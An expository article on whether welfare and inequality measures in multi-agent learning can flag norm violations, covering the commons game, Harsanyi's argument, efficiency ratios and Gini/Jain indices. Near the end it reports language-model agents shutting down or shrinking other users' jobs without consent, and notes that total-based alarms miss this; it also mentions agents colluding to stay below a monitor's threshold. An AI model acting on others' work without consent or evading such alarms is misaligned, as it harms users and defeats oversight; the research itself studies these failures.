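# Welfare and fairness measures as signals of norm violations among learning agents

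## Groups of learning agents, their norms and what a bad outcome is

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent learns from its own score. When the agents' interests partly conflict, no single agent's score shows how well the group is doing, because one agent can do well while a shared resource runs out or another agent gets nothing. Researchers therefore compute measures for the whole group, several of them from welfare economics, such as the sum of all scores or an index of inequality. Most use these measures to describe results, but some also treat a bad value as a sign that an agent has broken a norm, meaning a rule about acceptable behaviour in the group. This assumes that what agents received reflects what they did, but the two may be only weakly related.

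### Rewards, returns and Markov games

A reward is a number that an agent receives after it acts. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) built the commons game, in which agents move around a grid and earn rewards by collecting apples. A policy is an agent's rule for acting. Based on what the agent observes, it gives a probability to each possible action, such as stepping forward, turning or standing still. An agent learns by adjusting its policy so that actions that led to more reward become more frequent.

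The return is the total reward that one agent collects over an episode, which is one run of the game from start to reset:

$$R^i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r^i_t$$

Here $r^i_t$ is the reward of agent $i$ at step $t$, and $T$ is the length of the episode, about 1,000 steps in the commons game. During training, the algorithms usually maximise a discounted version of this sum, in which a reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. Perolat and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.99, so an apple a hundred steps away counts about 37 per cent as much as an apple now.

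A Markov game puts several such agents into one environment. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of the next state once everyone has acted, and a reward function for each agent. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the actions just taken. Because the next state depends on everyone's actions, no agent fully controls its own return. From any one agent's standpoint, the environment also keeps changing as the others learn and revise their policies.

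In the commons game, agents affect one another by changing how fast apples regrow. An empty spot with more than four apples close by regrows its apple with probability 0.1 per step. With three or four apples nearby the probability is 0.05, with one or two it is 0.01, and with none the spot stays bare until the episode ends. An agent alone on a small map learned to leave enough apples for regrowth, but a group did not. At the start of training, the group's members moved at random and gathered plenty. They then learned to head for dense patches, and after about 900 episodes the stock began to collapse in every run, with nothing left to regrow by about the halfway point. At worst, they collected less than half as many apples as when they moved at random. Every agent had become better at harvesting, and Perolat and colleagues concluded that tracking individual rewards was not enough to show the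 state of the group.

### Social dilemmas

The commons game is a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. The smallest example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), two players who cooperate get 3 each, two who defect get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while its partner gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whether its partner cooperates (4 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). Leibo and colleagues call the first motive greed and the second fear. Both players therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating.

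In a Markov game, no single move amounts to cooperating. Restraint in an orchard, for example, is a pattern spread over hundreds of steps, so Leibo and colleagues classify whole policies as cooperative or defecting. They measure a behaviour that varies by degree, such as how often a policy fires a beam that temporarily removes a rival from the game. Policies below one threshold count as cooperative, those above a higher threshold count as defecting, and those in between count as neither. They then play cooperative and defecting policies against each other. If the resulting payoffs satisfy the conditions for a dilemma, the game is a sequential social dilemma.

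Perolat and colleagues ran a similar test on the commons game, in which agents can tag one another, removing the tagged agent from the game for 25 steps. Late in training, an agent got a higher return with a tagging policy no matter how many others tagged, but the group's average return was highest when seven agents refrained from tagging.

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, give a more compact definition for two players. Cooperative policies are those that maximise the sum of the two players' expected earnings. A social dilemma is a game in which no cooperative policies form an equilibrium, meaning a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing policy alone. This definition equates cooperation with maximising the total, which is a contested choice.

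### Norms and violations

A social dilemma contains incentives and no rules. An agent that strips a patch of apples harms its neighbours, but it violates something only if the group has a norm against stripping. According to Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, social scientists tend to agree on the core of the idea: a rule about acceptable and unacceptable behaviour in a group, together with sanctions for breaking it. They turn this into a formal object for a game of two players, in which a norm $N$ supplies three things for each player $i$:

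$$\left(\Pi_i^N,\ p_i,\ \Pi_i^p\right) \quad \text{for } i = 1, 2$$

$\Pi_i^N$ is the set of normative policies, which player $i$ follows to comply with the norm. $\Pi_i^p$ is the set of punishment policies. The function $p_i$ is a rule for judging deviation that takes the history player $i$ has observed and returns True or False. A player's conduct is compatible with the norm if the player follows a normative policy while $p_i$ returns False and a punishment policy when it returns True.

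A violation is then an act that departs from the normative policies, whatever its outcome. But the rule uses one player's observations, and in most of these games an agent sees only part of the world, so the rule can return True when nobody has deviated.

Stastny and colleagues use a game in which two players repeatedly choose between B and S. If both choose B, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose S, they get 2 each, and if they choose differently, neither gets anything. "Always play B" and "always play S" are both possible norms. Under the first, a player can punish a deviator by continuing to play B, which leaves the deviator with 0. Choosing S violates the first norm and complies with the second, but the payoffs are the same under both, so nobody can tell from the payoffs alone whether the move was a violation.

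Other definitions involve sanctions. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, use one scheme that labels every action as punishable or not, and another that penalises agents for the punishable ones. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) defines behaviour as normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages its opposite. The pattern must hold across a large group of people who are mostly strangers. A written rule that no such pattern supports would not count, whereas the formal definition of Stastny and colleagues covers any rule that a designer writes down. According to the 2026 theory, the content of norms is also largely arbitrary, and societies function equally well with opposite norms. None of these definitions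 requires a violation to lower anybody's return.

### Waste, unfair shares and broken rules

A bad welfare or fairness score may mean that the group is wasting something, that its shares are unfair, or that an agent has broken a rule. Each can happen without the other two.

Waste can be defined exactly using Pareto-optimality. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no change could make one agent better off without making another worse off. A group wastes an opportunity when some change would leave everyone better off. An outcome can therefore have a lower total than another without being wasteful. In the game of B and S, playing S yields a total of 4 and playing B yields 5, yet both outcomes are Pareto-optimal because moving from either one to the other makes some agent worse off.

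An example of waste on its own comes from the game Escape Room, as run in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026). With five agents, three must pull a lever in the same step to open a door, and each loses 1 by pulling. Each agent standing at the door then earns 10. Agents that learned only from their own rewards never learned to pull, because pulling rewards only other agents, and everyone finished with 0. By taking turns at the lever, they could have earned 17 per episode in total, or 3.4 each on average. All the agents received equal shares, and the game has no rule about who should pull.

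Shares can also be unfair when nothing is wasted and no norm is violated, as when two players follow a norm of playing B and get 4 and 1. Mohamed and colleagues found a more lifelike case in Clean Up, a game in which apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and cleaning earns nothing. Among the groups whose division of work and apples they compared, the most productive gathered 1,530 apples. Its two poorest members did 96 per cent of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. The richest ate a third of the apples and hardly ever cleaned. No rule assigned the cleaning to anyone. It is hard to prove that a group in such a game wastes nothing, but the group that shared apples and work almost evenly gathered about 12 per cent fewer apples. Calling the uneven split unfair requires a standard of fairness, and there are several.

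Köster and colleagues designed an experiment in which agents can break a rule without causing waste or unfair shares. The agents forage for berries worth 4 points each. One colour is poisonous, and a hundred steps after eating it, an agent gets only 1 point from each further berry. In one version of the experiment, a taboo covers both the poisonous colour and a harmless one. An agent that eats either berry appears to the others in a different colour, and they may then punish it with a beam. The harmless berry feeds its eater as well as any other, and berries regrow so fast that there is little competition for them, so eating it harms nobody. When an agent is punished, it loses 35 points, while the punisher loses 20 and gains 35, which leaves the group 20 points down. If eating the harmless berry led to a fall in total reward, the fall would come from the enforcement, and if no agent enforced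 the taboo, the violation would not affect the returns.

Populations with the pointless taboo still learned to punish and to comply faster and more stably, and they did better in the middle stages of learning. Köster and colleagues attribute this to the extra practice in punishing.

### Reporting, training and raising an alarm

Whether a measure is good depends on its use, and the most common use is reporting results. Perolat and colleagues reported four figures for the commons game: total reward, equality, the average time at which agents collected their apples, and the average number of agents not tagged out. Total reward and equality are outcome measures, computed from what the agents received. The number of agents still in play is a conduct measure because it reflects what the agents did to one another. Recent papers also report both kinds. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference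 Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) reports total reward, equality and how unevenly the agents contribute labour to the public good, arguing that a single figure can mask high inequality. *Fairness over Equality* (2026), which studies groups with unequal types of agent, reports the average return and how many others each agent zapped. In their review, Du and colleagues found that everyone reports the total but that there is little consensus on the other measures. This does only modest harm in reporting, because readers can compare the figures.

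Researchers also train agents on a measure by building it into their rewards, and the agents then change their behaviour in whatever way they learn will improve it. Mohamed and colleagues gave some agents a penalty for being ahead of the others. When the penalty was strong and the agents had access to one another's true rewards, the Clean Up groups stopped eating apples altogether, so no agent was ahead.

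The most demanding use of a welfare or fairness measure is as an alarm that someone will act on. Alqithami (2025), in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS*, describes a supervisor that watches a running system and steps in when it detects trouble, by altering the agents' rewards or patching their policies. The designers declare a list of norms, each of which is a test that marks the current state and the agents' joint action as "safe" or "violate". One example requires the Gini coefficient, an inequality index that is 0 when all returns are equal, to stay below 0.3. Under this norm, a coefficient of 0.3 or more is itself the violation. Alqithami also allows for patterns that keep failing a test even though no single agent's policy encodes a violation. An inequality index is harder to use when the norm concerns conduct, such as a ban on driving others away, because the index is then only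 evidence that someone has broken the norm.

Such an alarm can fail by giving a signal when nobody has broken a norm (a false alarm) or by giving no signal when somebody has (a missed violation). A more sensitive threshold generally means fewer missed violations but more false alarms, and both do harm. Alqithami warns that in safety-critical settings an unnecessary intervention can do nearly as much harm as inaction, and also considers hostile agents that collude to trigger false alarms or stay just below the threshold. In the berry game, the harm from a false alarm is explicit. When a beam hits an innocent agent, the shooter loses 20 points and the target loses 35, so the group loses 55 points, compared with 20 when the target has broken a taboo.

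### Four harvests

An invented example makes these distinctions concrete. Five agents share a stock of apples that regrows only if enough apples stay on the trees. Their norm has two parts: no agent harvests a patch past the point at which it can recover, and no agent drives another away from the stock. Skill is free, so an agent may gather more than its neighbours if it is quicker. The returns over one episode might come out in any of these ways:

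| Harvest | Returns of the five agents | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | All kept to the norm |
| Collapse | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | All over-harvested |
| Exclusion | 60, 15, 15, 15, 15 | One drove the others off |
| Unequal skill | 30, 25, 20, 15, 10 | All kept to the norm; some were quicker |

Collapse resembles the worst stage of the commons game. Every agent has less than it would have had under restraint, so the group is wasting its stock. All five agents have violated the norm, even though their shares are equal.

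Exclusion also appears in the work of Perolat and colleagues, who gave one agent out of twelve the power to tag. That agent learned to hold a territory, kept the apples there in good supply and earned more than the others, who generally depleted the rest of the map. In their other runs, where every agent could tag, removing rivals reduced the pressure on the apple stock. The same effect explains how the excluder in the table can gain more than the other four lose.

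When agents differ in skill, the best harvester gathers three times as much as the worst, even though no agent has done anything wrong. An observer who sees only the returns needs a way to distinguish this inequality from inequality caused by some agents excluding others.

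## The case for adding up rewards

The simplest way to judge a group is to add up what its members received. The result is the group's utilitarian welfare:

$$U = \sum_{i=1}^{N} R^i$$

Here $N$ is the number of agents and $R^i$ is the return of agent $i$. Some researchers divide the sum by $N$ or by the length of the episode, which does not change how outcomes rank as long as both numbers stay fixed.

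The four harvests total 100 under restraint, 40 in the collapse, 120 under exclusion and 100 with unequal skill. An observer who tracked only the total would notice the collapse, and would rightly see nothing wrong when some agents were merely quicker than others. But they would also rate exclusion as the best harvest.

Adding up rewards has the advantage that any change that helps someone and hurts nobody raises the total. Suppose one agent under restraint found five extra apples that nobody else could have reached. The total would rise from 100 to 105, whereas an inequality index would get worse. An outcome with the highest attainable total is therefore always Pareto-optimal, because any change that helped someone and hurt nobody would raise the total further. However, the total can also rise when some agents lose, as it does under exclusion, where four agents lose 5 apples each and the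 fifth gains 40.

### Harsanyi's argument

Other formulas, such as multiplying returns when they are all positive, also rise whenever someone gains and nobody loses. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi published the best-known argument for adding specifically. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, point out that earlier utilitarians such as Mill and Sidgwick had taken adding for granted.

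Harsanyi's argument uses expected utility theory, in which a person assigns each possible outcome of a gamble a number, its utility, and prefers the gamble with the higher average utility, weighted by probability. Harsanyi assumed that each individual's good and the group's good both follow this theory. He also assumed a version of the Pareto principle: if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Together these assumptions imply that the value of an outcome for the group is a sum of the individuals' utilities.

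Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the proof with two people, Ann and Bob, who both like bananas most and coconuts least. On each person's scale, a banana counts as 1 and a coconut as 0. Suppose that Ann is indifferent between an apple and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of a banana and otherwise a coconut. An apple then has a utility of 0.6 for Ann. Suppose that, by the same test, a strawberry has a utility of 0.8 for Bob. To find out how good it is for the pair if Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry, compare two coin tosses:

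- **Shared luck:** on heads, Ann gets the apple and Bob gets the strawberry; on tails, both get coconuts.
- **Opposite luck:** on heads, Ann gets the apple and Bob gets a coconut; on tails, Ann gets a coconut and Bob gets the strawberry.

Ann has an even chance of an apple in either toss, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry. Neither toss is better for either of them, so by the Pareto principle the two are equally good overall. If $V$ is the value for the pair and two coconuts are worth 0, then

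$$\tfrac{1}{2}V(\text{apple, strawberry}) = \tfrac{1}{2}V(\text{apple, coconut}) + \tfrac{1}{2}V(\text{coconut, strawberry})$$

Doubling both sides shows that the value of the two fruits together is the value of Ann's apple plus the value of Bob's strawberry. If two bananas are worth 1 to the pair and both people count equally, each banana contributes 0.5. The apple and the strawberry together are then worth 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7.

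Someone who values equality for its own sake will object to treating the tosses as equally good. With shared luck, Ann and Bob end up roughly level however the coin lands, while with opposite luck one of them always ends up with a coconut. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves accepts that such a person has a principled reason to reject this form of the Pareto principle. The theorem therefore cannot persuade a committed egalitarian, but it shows which assumption they have to reject.

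Harsanyi had a second argument, in which an impartial observer chooses between outcomes with an equal chance of being any member of the group. In the four harvests, this observer could expect 20 apples under restraint, 8 in the collapse, 24 under exclusion and 20 with unequal skill, and would choose exclusion. The philosopher John Rawls held that such an observer would instead judge each outcome by its worst position. Harsanyi replied in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* that Rawls's rule leads to absurd decisions.

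A different objection, from the economist Amartya Sen, is that Harsanyi's utilities may not measure well-being. If a person's utility is the square root of their well-being, two people with 5 units of well-being each have a total utility of about 4.5, while a person with 10 units and a person with none have about 3.2. Adding utilities then favours the equal split, although total well-being is the same. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise scale before decision theory, so Harsanyi's utilities are a reasonable way to give it one.

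Sen's gap is narrower for learning agents than for people. Training pushes an agent to maximise its expected return, so it should be indifferent between ten apples for certain and a coin toss for twenty or none at the same moment. To the extent that training succeeds, an agent's (discounted) return is its utility in Harsanyi's sense. But Harsanyi's theorem does not determine how many points for one agent are worth a point for another, which matters when designers give agents different reward scales.

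### Cooperation as a larger total

Researchers who study learning agents rarely cite Harsanyi, but many of them build the sum into their definition of cooperation. Lerer and Peysakhovich did so for two players. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, do so for any number. They divide policies into cooperative and defecting ones, and they call the game a social dilemma if it meets three conditions:

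1. The group's total is always higher if an agent cooperates than if it defects.
2. For each agent, there is at least one combination of the others' policies against which it earns more by defecting.
3. Every agent prefers everyone cooperating to everyone defecting.

An agent that raises the total reward by driving its neighbours away counts as a cooperator under the first condition. The definition works best in games where agents can raise the total only by showing restraint or doing a share of the work.

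Willis and colleagues use it to measure how far agents must care about one another before cooperation pays. Their agents agree in advance to exchange part of their rewards. Each agent keeps a share $s$ of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the other $n-1$:

$$R_i' = sR_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

When $s = 1/n$, every agent receives the group's average reward, so maximizing its own reward also maximizes the total. The self-interest level $s^*$ is the largest share of their rewards that agents can keep while all still prefer to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma of Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, a player facing a cooperator gets 3 points by cooperating, but by defecting earns 4 and keeps $4s$. Against a defector, a player gets $4(1-s)$ by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperation pays more in both cases when $s$ is below 0.75, so the players must hand over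 more than a quarter of what they earn.

Nobody can work out the self-interest level of larger games on paper, so Willis and colleagues estimated it by training agents in Melting Pot, a collection of test games. One of these, Commons Harvest, resembles the commons game. They began with a single agent and added others one at a time. Groups of two to four kept the apples growing, but groups of five to seven stripped the patches. With seven agents, they then lowered $s$ in steps. The group gathered an average of 295 apples over five training runs at 0.33, and 540 at 0.29, so they place the self-interest level between those two values. At 0.29, each agent gives an apple it eats about two and a half times as much weight as one eaten by any other agent.

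In Clean Up the level was slightly lower, between 0.25 and 0.29. In a third game, Externality Mushrooms, exchanging rewards did not improve the total, although the rules appeared to reward selfishness at the group's expense. Mushrooms that benefit everyone also spread when agents eat them, so even a selfish agent gains by eating them. The total was highest when one agent out of five followed the policy labelled as defecting. This breaks the first condition, so a designer can evidently be wrong about whether a game contains a dilemma.

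A supervisor could use the self-interest level to find where agents have strong reasons to harm the group, before any of them does so. The level can't be used to tell whether a particular agent has acted on those reasons. It also depends on the learning algorithm, because a poor one may miss a cooperative solution that agents would prefer. When Willis and colleagues started from policies with no experience of other agents, groups also learned to cooperate at values of $s$ slightly above the estimated level, although more slowly.

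Exchanging rewards also changes what a low return means. In one recorded run of Clean Up, an agent cleaned full-time and harvested no apples, but it received part of the reward for every apple the others ate. An observer who counted only harvested apples would mistake this agent for a victim.

### The best achievable total

A total is hard to interpret on its own. Forty apples is a poor harvest only because the trees could have yielded far more. To use the sum as an alarm, an observer therefore compares it with the best total that the group could have achieved:

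$$\text{efficiency ratio} = \frac{U_{\text{achieved}}}{U_{\text{best}}}$$

A ratio well below 1 is the signal of a norm violation. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a set of tests for agents built on language models, includes this ratio. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) applies it to a simulation of how residents spread across a city's blocks, and adds a Gini index because the ratio can be high even when some blocks are nearly empty.

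The choice of $U_{\text{best}}$ determines what sets off the alarm. If $U_{\text{best}}$ is 100 apples, the total for restraint in the four harvests, restraint has a ratio of 1 and the collapse has a ratio of 0.4. But 120 apples are possible with exclusion. If $U_{\text{best}}$ is 120, the ratio for restraint falls to 0.83, and an alarm set at 0.9 would go off even though all five agents had kept to their norm. To avoid this false alarm, the observer has to set $U_{\text{best}}$ to the highest total that agents can reach without breaking the norm, which requires knowing the norm first.

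In most games with space and movement, nobody knows the best total under any rule, because finding it would mean searching every combination of the agents' policies. Willis and colleagues therefore used the results of training agents on the group's total as their benchmark for full cooperation. A group can match that benchmark and still fall far short of the maximum. In Commons Harvest, seven agents trained this way gathered less together than a single agent had gathered alone. All seven would have been better off if one had harvested for everyone while the other six stood idle.

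A low ratio also does not identify the cause. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could complete all eight jobs only if at least six requested one resource and at least two requested another. When the experimenters gave each agent in a group a different number, the overall split of requests hardly changed, but choices within groups were mixed enough for nine groups to complete every job. The agents had lacked a way to choose differently from one another, and a total that falls short for this reason is not evidence that anyone broke a rule.

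Opposite mistakes can produce the same total reward. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had language models write programs that control agents in Clean Up and improve them over three rounds. In this version of the game, an agent loses 1 point each time it uses the cleaning beam. With too few cleaners, pollution stops the apples from growing, and with too many, the points lost to cleaning outweigh those gained from extra apples. A model cannot determine from the average reward alone which mistake it has made. Gallego compared programs improved using only the reward with programs improved using measures of equality, sustainability and peace as well. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the group's reward per step reached 2.75 with the extra measures and 1.79 without them. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it reached 1.37 with them and 1.14 without. The runs varied widely and their ranges overlapped, so the size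 of the gain is uncertain. The result is still compatible with judging a group by its total reward, since the extra measures served to raise that total.

### Efficiency, sustainability and peace

These additional measures come from Perolat and colleagues, who introduced them with the commons game because they thought that no single number could track a group whose members' interests partly conflict. One of the four is equality, which is based on the Gini coefficient. The other three are efficiency ($U$), sustainability ($S$) and peace ($P$):

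$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} R^i}{T}\right]$$

$$S = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[t^1 + t^2 + \dots + t^N\right]}{N}$$

$$P = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[n_1 + n_2 + \dots + n_T\right]}{T}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. Efficiency is the sum of all returns divided by the number of steps $T$ in an episode.

Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their rewards, where $t^i$ is agent $i$'s own average. An agent that picks apples evenly over 1,000 steps has an average time of about 500, while one that picks all its apples evenly over the first 200 steps has an average of about 100. An observer can therefore recognise a collapse from a low value without knowing the best achievable total. But sustainability does not measure how much the group gathers. In Gathering, another of Gallego's games, a simple learning algorithm scored 508 on sustainability, slightly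 more than the best program's 503, although the group using the best program gathered six times as much.

Peace, $P$, is the average of $n_t$, the number of agents not serving a time-out at step $t$. With twelve agents, $P$ is 12 if nobody ever tags anyone. Each successful tag removes an agent for 25 steps, so forty tags in an episode of 1,000 steps lower $P$ by 1. Peace drops by the same amount whether agents tag a neighbour to take its apples or to stop it from stripping a patch. *Gossip Agents* (2026), which reports the same measures for a similar harvesting game, adds the share of beam shots that hit agents with a bad reputation. This figure helps separate punishment from aggression if the reputations are deserved.

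### How the commons recovered

In the commons game, an agent gets no reward for firing the beam and no direct penalty for being hit. The shooter loses the time it spends aiming, and the target misses the apples it could have gathered while out of play. Perolat and colleagues describe three phases of learning in this game, which they call naivety, tragedy and maturity.

Naivety is the early period of plenty, when efficiency is close to its peak. Tagging doesn't benefit the agents, so they learn to stop, and peace rises. The tragedy begins at about episode 900, when the stock starts to collapse and efficiency falls with it.

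The recovery, or maturity, begins at around episode 1,500. Agents learn to tag a rival when apples are scarce and take the apples it would have eaten. They then learn to tag even as apples become more plentiful. Peace steadily declines, but efficiency and sustainability climb back to slightly above their original levels because a removed agent cannot eat. If peace falls from 12 to 9, for example, only nine agents are harvesting at any moment, and the apples have more time to regrow. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, sustainability ended up considerably lower.

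This recovery is the central objection to using the sum of rewards as an alarm. The total rose when the agents learned to remove one another, as it would have if they had learned restraint. Under a norm against driving others from the stock, violations increased while the total improved. An observer who watched only the total would have raised the alarm during the tragedy and called it off as the attacks spread.

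Utilitarians have several answers. One is that the final state of the game falls short even when judged by total reward. Late in training, an agent always got a higher return by tagging, so the only stable outcome was for all twelve agents to tag. The total would have been higher if seven of them had refrained, so Perolat and colleagues call this outcome deficient for the group. Another answer is that non-taggers can benefit from other agents' tagging. After 500 episodes of training, switching one more agent to tagging raised the returns of both taggers and non-taggers, which weakens the idea that tagging is pure harm. Still, the total is highest when five agents tag, so an observer who aims for the highest total would still accept a good deal of tagging.

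Another answer is that the total already includes every loss defined in the game. A removed agent loses only the apples it would have collected. If designers think removal is bad in itself, they can add a penalty for it to the sum. In the four harvests, exclusion yields 20 more apples than restraint, so a penalty of more than 5 apples for each of the four excluded agents would put exclusion below restraint. But designers would have to know in advance which acts to penalise and by how much. If the gain from a violation exceeded the penalty, the total would still rise. And if designers know which acts break the norm and can detect them well enough to penalise them, they can also count those acts directly.

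Finally, a larger total is worth having because the group can share it. Divided equally, the 120 apples gathered under exclusion would give each agent 24, more than the 20 it gets under restraint. This is a good reason to want both a large total and some way of sharing it. In the commons game, though, agents cannot give each other apples, and the excluder in the table keeps its 60. In the reputation experiments in *Gossip Agents*, when the system broadcast reputations to everyone, agents gathered more and harvested more sustainably than agents without reputations, but their returns were less equal.

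### One agent for everyone or one for each user

The same conflict between the total and the treatment of individuals appears among agents that work for different people. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested up to five language models in 77 scenarios across four settings in which users compete for something scarce. They compared a coordinator, a single agent that serves all the users, with a team in which each user has a separate agent. Agents in some teams could message one another, and agents in other teams could not. All the agents were trained before the tests, so the experiments show how they coordinate, not how they learn.

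In one setting, between four and sixteen researchers share an overnight budget for computing jobs. Because the scenarios list every job, its cost and its value, Paliskara and colleagues could find the best achievable total by checking every combination of jobs that fits the budget. They then scored each group by the value of its completed jobs as a share of that optimum, which is the efficiency ratio with some jobs weighted more heavily than others. In a second setting, four programmers want to get their fixes into a software release before a deadline. In a third, a fully booked clinic has to find appointments for urgent patients and rebook the patients it displaces. The table gives the scores of two models made by Anthropic, with teams that could exchange messages:

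| Setting and score | Claude Opus 5: team | Claude Opus 5: coordinator | Claude Sonnet 5: team | Claude Sonnet 5: coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget, share of best job value | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Software release, share of best release value | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic, urgent and displaced patients both booked (facts spread over several calls) | 70% | 85% | 45% | 60% |

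In the fourth setting, personal assistants arrange a shared order or booking, and the score depends on whether the result honours a particular request from one user. Coordinators honoured it about twice as often as teams. Without a message channel, teams sharing a computing budget reached 7 per cent of the optimum with Opus 5 and 2 per cent with Sonnet 5.

The coordinator is a useful baseline because it has no other agents to compete with or wait for. With Opus 5, it still fell 36 per cent short of the optimum in the computing setting. An observer who compared a team only with the optimum would therefore blame conflict between agents for losses that a single agent also suffers. The gap between the coordinator's 64 per cent and the team's 30 per cent is a better estimate of what the group lost by splitting the work.

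Much of that gap seems to come from agents that did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Paliskara and colleagues then added a leader that had no jobs of its own and told it to rank jobs by value. With four or eight users, these teams did better than the coordinator. In this setting, a low total is good evidence that the group needs help setting priorities, but weak evidence that any agent has done wrong.

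Some agents did behave in ways that their users could reasonably resent. Those built on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Sonnet 5, one of the models being compared, judged whether the other agents had consented, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgements against human judgements. Episodes with such interference usually scored higher than episodes of the same scenario without it. This does not prove that the interference raised scores, but stopping a minor job can free up the budget for an important one, much as tagging a rival leaves more apples to regrow. An alarm that depends on a falling total would tend to miss episodes in which agents shut down one another's work.

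## The case for measuring inequality

A group's total return can be high because one of its members gets nothing. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found this in Harvest, a variant of the commons game. In some training runs, one agent never learned to collect apples. Those runs had very high totals because, with one fewer competitor, the other agents could harvest sustainably more easily. Jaques and colleagues called this a spurious solution and left such runs out of their main results. As an alternative, they multiplied each group's total by an index of how equal its members' returns were.

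The moral objection to totals is older. Parfit (1997) discusses a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, in which a parent can give a large benefit to one child or a smaller one to another child who is worse off. Nagel thinks it is more urgent to help the second child. A utilitarian would help the first, because only the size of the benefit matters. Totals also ignore who is worse off, since an apple adds 1 whether it goes to an agent with 60 apples or to one with 15.

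An inequality index measures the gaps between agents, which is a narrower concept than fairness. Chen and Hooker (2021), in *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model*, note that some philosophers see a basic duty to strive for equality, while others think inequality is unfair only when it lowers total welfare. They recommend an equality measure when an equal distribution is itself the main goal.

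### The Gini coefficient and the Jain index

The Gini coefficient adds up the gaps between all pairs of agents, counting each pair once, and divides by the total times the size of the group:

$$G = \frac{1}{N\,U}\sum_{i<j}|R^i - R^j|, \qquad U = \text{the group's total}$$

Perolat and colleagues introduced an equality metric for the commons game, $E = 1 - G$, where $G$ is the Gini coefficient and $E = 1$ means that all returns are equal. In the exclusion harvest, one agent has 60 apples and the other four have 15 each. The four gaps of 45 add up to 180, and dividing by the number of agents times the total harvest (5 × 120) gives a Gini coefficient of 0.30.

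The highest possible value depends on group size. If one agent has everything, the coefficient is $(N-1)/N$, or 0.8 for five agents. For two agents it is 0.5, the value that *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) gives for complete inequality in a two-player trading game. Some researchers replace $N$ in the denominator with $N-1$ so that the maximum is always 1, which would raise the exclusion score to 0.375. Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the formula and group size match.

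Engineers often prefer the Jain index, which Jain, Chiu and Hawe (1984), in *A Quantitative Measure of Fairness and Discrimination for Resource Allocation in Shared Computer Systems*, devised for computer networks:

$$J = \frac{(\text{mean return})^2}{\text{mean of the squared returns}}$$

Jain's index, $J$, equals 1 when all shares are equal and $1/N$ when one of $N$ agents has everything. Jain and colleagues chose this formula partly because its values are easy to interpret. If 20 dollars is split among 100 people by giving ten of them 2 dollars each, the index is 0.10, the fraction of people who got anything. The index can also be calculated from the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the mean, as $J = 1/(1 + CV^2)$.

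| Harvest | Total | Gini | Equality | Jain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 100 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Collapse | 40 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Exclusion | 120 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Unequal skill | 100 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Both indices rank exclusion last, although it has the highest total. But they give a perfect score to the collapse, in which all five agents broke the norm, and a lower score to the harvest in which some agents were merely quicker.

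### Transfers and scale

These mistakes follow from two properties that economists want an inequality index to have. One is the Pigou–Dalton principle: a transfer from a richer agent to a poorer one must not count as a worsening, as long as the receiver does not end up ahead of the giver. For a welfare function $W$ and a transfer of size $\varepsilon$ from agent $j$ to agent $i$,

$$W(\dots, R^i + \varepsilon, \dots, R^j - \varepsilon, \dots) \ge W(\dots, R^i, \dots, R^j, \dots) \quad \text{if } R^i + \varepsilon \le R^j - \varepsilon$$

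The total passes this test only because a transfer does not change it. Under unequal skill, moving 5 apples from the agent with 30 to the agent with 10 leaves the total at 100 but lowers the Gini coefficient from 0.20 to 0.12.

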